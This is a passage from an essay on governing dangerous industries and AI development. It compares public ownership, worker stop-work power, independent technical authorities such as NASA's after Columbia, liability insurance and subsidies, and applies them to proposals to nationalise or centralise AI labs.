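Anthropic's stock market listing could eventually provide better evidence. Researchers could compare the share of staff and computing power that it devotes to safety before and after November 2026 with the shares at developers that stayed private. The companies would need to publish these figures regularly and count the same activities as safety work.

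## What each view implies for governance

If competition for profit makes organisations neglect safety, governments can take dangerous industries into public ownership, give workers power over hazards, or limit competition. If scarcity is to blame, changing the owner will not help much. Organisations need spare money and time that managers cannot take away, safety staff with their own budget and the authority to stop work, and outside inspectors for public bodies as well as firms. Economists who blame the rules would use liability, compulsory insurance, fines and disclosure to make decision-makers bear more of the harm they cause.

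The table compares these instruments using the safety model. An instrument can raise *b* (the share of the loss borne), lower *m* (the weight on resources), or change decision-makers' goals.

| Instrument | Share of the loss borne (b) | Weight on resources (m) | Goal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Rises if officials answer for harm | Falls only if budgets and deadlines are generous | Public purposes replace profit | Officials chase output, and regulators go easy on them |
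| Worker power over hazards | Rises, because people at risk help to decide | Little effect | Workers' safety counts for more | Unions weaken, and neighbours have no say |
| Limits on competition | Little effect | Falls | No change | Foreign rivals remain, or firms keep the gain as profit |
| Protected slack | Little effect | Falls | No change | Managers cut it first in a bad year |
| Independent safety staff | Little effect | Matters less in their decisions | Some staff have safety as their only job | Leaders overrule them or cut their budget |
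| Outside inspection | Rises if inspectors can impose penalties | Little effect | No change | Industry influences inspectors or hides things from them |
| Liability | Rises | Little effect | No change | Firms cannot pay, or victims cannot prove the cause |
| Compulsory insurance | Rises if premiums follow the risk | Little effect | No change | Insurers cannot judge the risk |
| Fines | Rises | May rise in a poor organisation | No change | Fines are too small, or encourage concealment |
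| Disclosure | Rises through reputation | Little effect | No change | Organisations report falsely |

A remedy can work even when it targets the wrong cause, because safety spending in the model depends only on the ratio *b/m*. The ministry that bears all the harm but values resources threefold would spend the right amount if it had to pay three times the harm it caused. In practice, such a penalty would take money from an organisation already short of it, which could raise *m* further.

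### NASA's technical authority

After the loss of *Columbia*, the investigators wanted to take some decisions away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Spaceflight Now reproduces their recommendation for an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check that each shuttle was ready for launch. Headquarters would fund it directly. Troxell's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis* quotes the condition that it have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

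These powers would have mattered before *Columbia*'s last flight. When foam hit a booster in October 2002, the managers who played down the incident also had a launch date to meet. An authority with no launch date to meet could have treated the foam as a serious anomaly and grounded the shuttle until engineers had dealt with it. NASA's existing safety staff were in a weak position to do this because their funding came from the programmes they checked.

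NASA first gave the new authority to individual experts called warrant holders. The chief engineer appointed them for particular systems, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and particular branches of engineering. They did not report to programme managers, and a central fund paid for their work. On questions of human safety they had the same authority as a programme manager, and headquarters settled disagreements. A task group that reviewed NASA's preparations for flying again judged that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef.

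The warrant holders lasted about a year before Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, moved their authority into the ordinary engineering departments. He kept the rule that programme managers could not change the requirements for safe operation, so the reform survived in a different form. But the change showed that an administrator could redesign the check on NASA's managers without asking Congress.

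NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe the system that followed, which covers every spaceflight programme. Separate authorities for engineering, safety and health receive their funding from outside the programmes. A manager who asks to waive one of these authorities' requirements must accept the answer, appeal to a higher level or withdraw the request.

Managers keep control of many other decisions. Suppose NASA requires a tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and a project chooses a factor of 1.8 because the technology is new. The project can later return to 1.5, but no lower, without the technical authority's approval. The authority can object, but a project may generally proceed "at risk" while the objection moves up the hierarchy. The objection can go as high as NASA's administrator, who is also responsible for the agency's budget and deadlines.

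The shuttle flew 22 more missions after *Columbia* without losing a crew. That is weak evidence for the reform, because at the earlier estimate of 98 per cent success per flight, NASA had a 64 per cent chance of doing so without any improvement. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) records a decision to leave the arrangement's structure and independent funding unchanged.

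The system did not prevent a serious failure with Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to take astronauts to the International Space Station. In June 2024 several thrusters failed on the way there, with two astronauts on board. Their eight-day trip lasted nine months, and they came home in a SpaceX capsule. Aerospace America reports that investigators found NASA had at times put its wish to have two companies carrying crews ahead of technical concerns. NASA had also supervised Boeing too lightly to learn what it needed to certify the capsule with confidence. Separate funding does not help safety staff much if they lack information about the machine.

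The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created in 1968 after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, had warned NASA about its contracts. NASA published the panel's latest annual report in February 2026. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026), the panel had asked four years earlier for clearer rules on when to build, manage or buy a spacecraft. The new report found that fixed-price contracts had reduced NASA's ability to oversee the companies, and that budget cuts had pushed the space station close to the limits of safe operation. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* adds that NASA's staff will shrink to its smallest size since 1960. The panel can criticise NASA publicly, but it only advises, so it cannot stop NASA from flying.

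### Workers who can stop production

Miners have a stronger reason than most managers to stop dangerous work, because it may kill them. A contract between the United Mine Workers and American coal companies lets the union's safety committee at a mine close a hazardous section in extreme cases. Committee members also inspect the mine themselves, accompany government inspectors and train other miners.

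*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, using data on each mine's injuries, coal seams, size and methods. Union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare, but even 29 per cent is a large difference. The effect was stronger in larger mines.

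Union mines also reported more injuries in total, probably because their miners were more willing to report minor ones. Such differences in reporting can make the total misleading. Suppose a union mine has 10 serious injuries and 50 minor ones, and reports them all. A non-union mine of the same size has 13 serious injuries and 60 minor ones, but reports only half of the minor ones, for a total of 43. The union mine's reported total is about 40 per cent higher, even though it had fewer injuries of both kinds.

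Under-reporting may explain why research on the 1970s tended to find more injuries in union mines. A National Research Council study found that the difference disappeared when it counted only injuries that were harder to hide. Strikes may also have kept the union from improving safety in those years. American bituminous coal mines had 414 strikes in 1978 alone. But Morantz notes that most studies of other industries, from British manufacturing to New Jersey's public sector, have also not found fewer accidents among unionised workers. Coal miners may be unusual because their committees can stop production.

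Her study cannot rule out that other differences between the mines may explain the gap, because nobody assigned unions at random. But all the mines had to sell coal in a market economy, so if unions caused even part of the gap, workers can gain some protection while competition continues. This fits Noble's version of the case against capitalism, in which employers' control over work is part of the problem. It also fits the economists' view, since *b* rises when the people who would get hurt help decide.

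Union protection lasts only as long as the union does. In These Times' *When Unions Save Lives* reports that the share of mines with a union fell from almost 20 per cent in 1993 to less than 10 per cent in 2010, and that Kentucky had no union coal mines left. Workers may also take risks for money, as the piece-workers at Red Star did. And a union has no particular duty to people outside the workplace, who suffered most at Bhopal.

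That last limit matters most for AI. A developer's staff know more about its models than anyone else does, and they sometimes organise. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* describes an open letter in which 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees urged their companies to refuse certain military and surveillance uses. But most of the people AI might harm don't work for these developers, and many employees own shares that rise in value when their company gets ahead. So while employees can warn others of danger, they have less reason than miners to stop work.

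### When the state is both producer and regulator

A state that owns a dangerous industry has to enforce safety rules against itself. At Chernobyl, the regulator belonged to the same authorities that built and ran the reactors. The usual remedy is to give the regulator and the producer different leaders and budgets, as China did when it created its national mine inspectorate. In 1974, the US Congress similarly abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the nuclear power industry, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

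Conflicts between production and safety can also arise without ownership. Private companies drilled for oil in the North Sea, but the British department with the final say over their safety was also responsible for energy supply. A regulator therefore has to be independent of everyone who wants more output, including ministers with no stake in the companies.

Even a separate regulator can end up serving the industry it supervises, which political scientists call capture. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* lists Perrow's complaints about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission: that the industry had captured it, that its commissioners owed too much to politicians, and that it had too few staff for intensive inspections. A state-owned producer might capture its regulator even more easily if both answer to the same government. Campaign groups and journalists can counteract this, because they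 keep following a danger after most of the public has lost interest. Soviet officials, who controlled the press, could hide the weaknesses of their reactors for years.

Fines work poorly against public bodies, since taxpayers pay them. A regulator can instead publish what it finds, hold officials personally responsible or order a plant to shut down. Governments are most likely to resist such an order during a shortage, when they need the plant's output. The regulator's power depends partly on spare capacity, because a country with extra power stations can close a dangerous one and still meet demand.

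### Nationalising or centralising AI

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over both companies if investors lose faith in them. They think investors could lose faith because a new model loses most of its value within months and rivals give away models that are nearly as good. Researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities. Both companies filed for stock market listings in June 2026, two months before the proposal appeared.

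This plan would remove shareholders, which addresses the case against capitalism. Schneier and Sanders also want the laboratories to make AI useful to the public instead of trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Giving up the race to build AGI would probably do more for safety than changing who owns the laboratories, because it would remove much of the pressure to finish first.

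However, a government could easily resume the race. Schneier and Sanders point to America's public programmes in spaceflight and nuclear power as successes, but those programmes also lost two shuttles and caused the contamination from Hanford. A laboratory that needed money from Congress every year might promise too much, as NASA did. It would also still be competing with Google, Meta and the Chinese developers.

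The prospect of a takeover could also affect how developers behave beforehand. If they expect the state to save them, their budget constraints soften and they have less to fear from failure. Schneier and Sanders would reduce this danger by refusing to pay off executives and investors, though researchers would still expect their laboratories to survive.

Sam Altman has also raised the idea of public control, writing in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot. He added that this did not seem very likely, and that he favoured a close partnership between governments and companies. It is unclear from his remark whether the government would take over to be careful or to win. In the race example from the previous section, a government took care when it bore more of the harm, but hurried once it thought its security depended on winning.

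The American government's existing partnership with AI companies mixes the roles of regulator and customer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the American approach "soft nationalization", in which companies stay private but the state gains growing influence over their models. Under a voluntary arrangement of June 2026, developers can let the government test powerful models before release. Reports that month suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Officials who judge whether a model is safe may therefore work for a government that wants to use it, much as Britain's energy department wanted oil.

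Closer ties between American developers and the state could worsen the rivalry with China. The Cairo Review's analysis warns that China may come to see these developers as part of a national security project and respond by drawing its own closer to the state. Beijing has less need to seize companies because it can already steer them through regulation, planning and access to computing power. Nationalising laboratories might also drive away its best researchers.

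*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more drastic step, in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this would be wise, and considers how to make it less dangerous. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping, so leaders would have time to act. Staff could object through a representative who kept their names secret, and the process would have to resolve objections, not just record them.

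The project would also have a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of a new model. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Developers would have to show that the work was safe before continuing past certain checkpoints, whereas the engineers who objected to the *Challenger* launch were overruled because they could not prove that it was unsafe.

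These features resemble the authority that the *Columbia* investigators wanted. One important improvement is that Congress would give the board its powers, so the head of the project could not redesign it as NASA's administrator redesigned the warrant holders. A single project would also end the race between American companies. But Hastings-Woodhouse says that stopping authoritarian states from using AI to dominate the world should be a key priority, while leaving leaders free to abandon the race if they cannot win it safely. A board might find it very hard to stop work if the president believed that China was a few months behind.

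### Making AI developers buy insurance

Economists propose insurance as an alternative that leaves the companies private. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall. Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, as it could in workers' compensation. Insurers can counter this with inspections and risk-based premiums. They can also make customers pay part of each loss, refuse to cover the worst risks, fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Insurers improve safety only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

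Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers have little reason to punish a developer for them. A developer may also be too poor to pay for a catastrophe, too optimistic to expect one, or confident that the government would rescue it. Requiring insurance could correct each of these problems if the insurer judged the risk well.

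Competition can also make insurance less effective, because insurers sometimes charge too little for a risk to win customers from one another. Marx's argument therefore applies to insurers as well as to the firms they are supposed to restrain. Trout recommends a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, preferably a mutual, which its customers own jointly. Each developer would then lose money when another had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist that its rivals take care. The law would also stop developers from insuring themselves through companies they own.

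Whether insurance leads a developer to adopt a safeguard depends largely on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would do $500 billion of harm. If the insurer puts the chance without the safeguard at 1 per cent a year, the safeguard cuts a fair premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and the developer buys it. If the insurer puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, the safeguard cuts the premium by only $0.25 billion, and the developer does not buy it. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to work out the right figure. A premium for human extinction would be meaningless, because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

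Insurance would also work poorly under nationalisation. Governments usually pay for their own losses, and a public laboratory that did buy cover could ask Congress for the premium. An American law requiring insurance would not bind developers in rival states such as China, and if the premiums slowed American companies down, the government might waive the requirement or promise to cover part of the loss.

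### Measures that fit all three diagnoses

Some measures are worth taking even if we do not know which diagnosis is right. In the safety model, a subsidy can correct for several causes of underspending. The table shows what happens if the government pays 70 per cent of all safety spending.

| Decision-maker | Safety spending without the subsidy | Safety spending with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that bears 30% of the loss | 11.0 | 23.0 |
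| Ministry that values resources threefold | 12.0 | 24.1 |
| Manager who thinks the initial risk is 3% when it is 10% | 11.0 | 23.0 |
| Organisation that already spends the right amount | 23.0 | 35.1 |

The best level is 23.0, so the same subsidy almost exactly corrects all three shortfalls. But it would waste money on an organisation that was already careful, and it works only for things an inspector can count, such as gas sensors, not for a manager's willingness to stop production when an alarm sounds. Organisations would also be tempted to label ordinary spending as safety spending. In AI, where computing power is scarce, a government could offer it free for safety research and check how researchers used it, which would be more reliable than a company's promise to set some aside.

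An authority that can stop work also makes sense under each diagnosis, provided that its members do not gain from output and that the law protects their budget and powers. It would restrain a firm under pressure from shareholders, an agency with an impossible deadline, or a manager who expects others to bear the consequences of an accident. NASA's experience suggests that the authority needs its own technical experts as well as its own budget. Work should stop while the authority considers a serious objection, since a project that can proceed "at risk" may finish before the authority decides.

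Outside inspection and published records of serious harm are similarly useful because they give courts and insurers the facts they need to make an organisation pay, and show whether accidents rise when budgets fall or owners change. Inspectors should focus on deaths and severe injuries, which are harder to hide than minor ones, and should protect workers who report them. For AI, inspectors would also need access to models that a developer uses internally but has not released, because a dangerous model could cause harm before anyone sells it.

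None of these measures is secure if a government believes it is losing a race with another state. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes research into how to verify an international agreement, for example through controls built into AI chips. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI vice president, has suggested a global body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that might include China, according to the Cairo Review.

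The race example shows how strong such an agreement would have to be. The government that thought its security was at stake gained 60 by hurrying and added 50 to its expected loss. If inspectors caught half of all violations early enough to prevent both the gain and the danger, these figures would fall to 30 and 25, and the gain would still exceed the added loss. The result would change if a government that was caught also had to fall behind, so that its chance of winning dropped from 50 to 20 per cent. A government that hurried while its rival kept to the agreement would then win 80 per cent of the time if it escaped detection and 20 per cent if it was caught. Its average chance of winning would be 50 per cent, the same as if it had taken care, so hurrying would only add danger.
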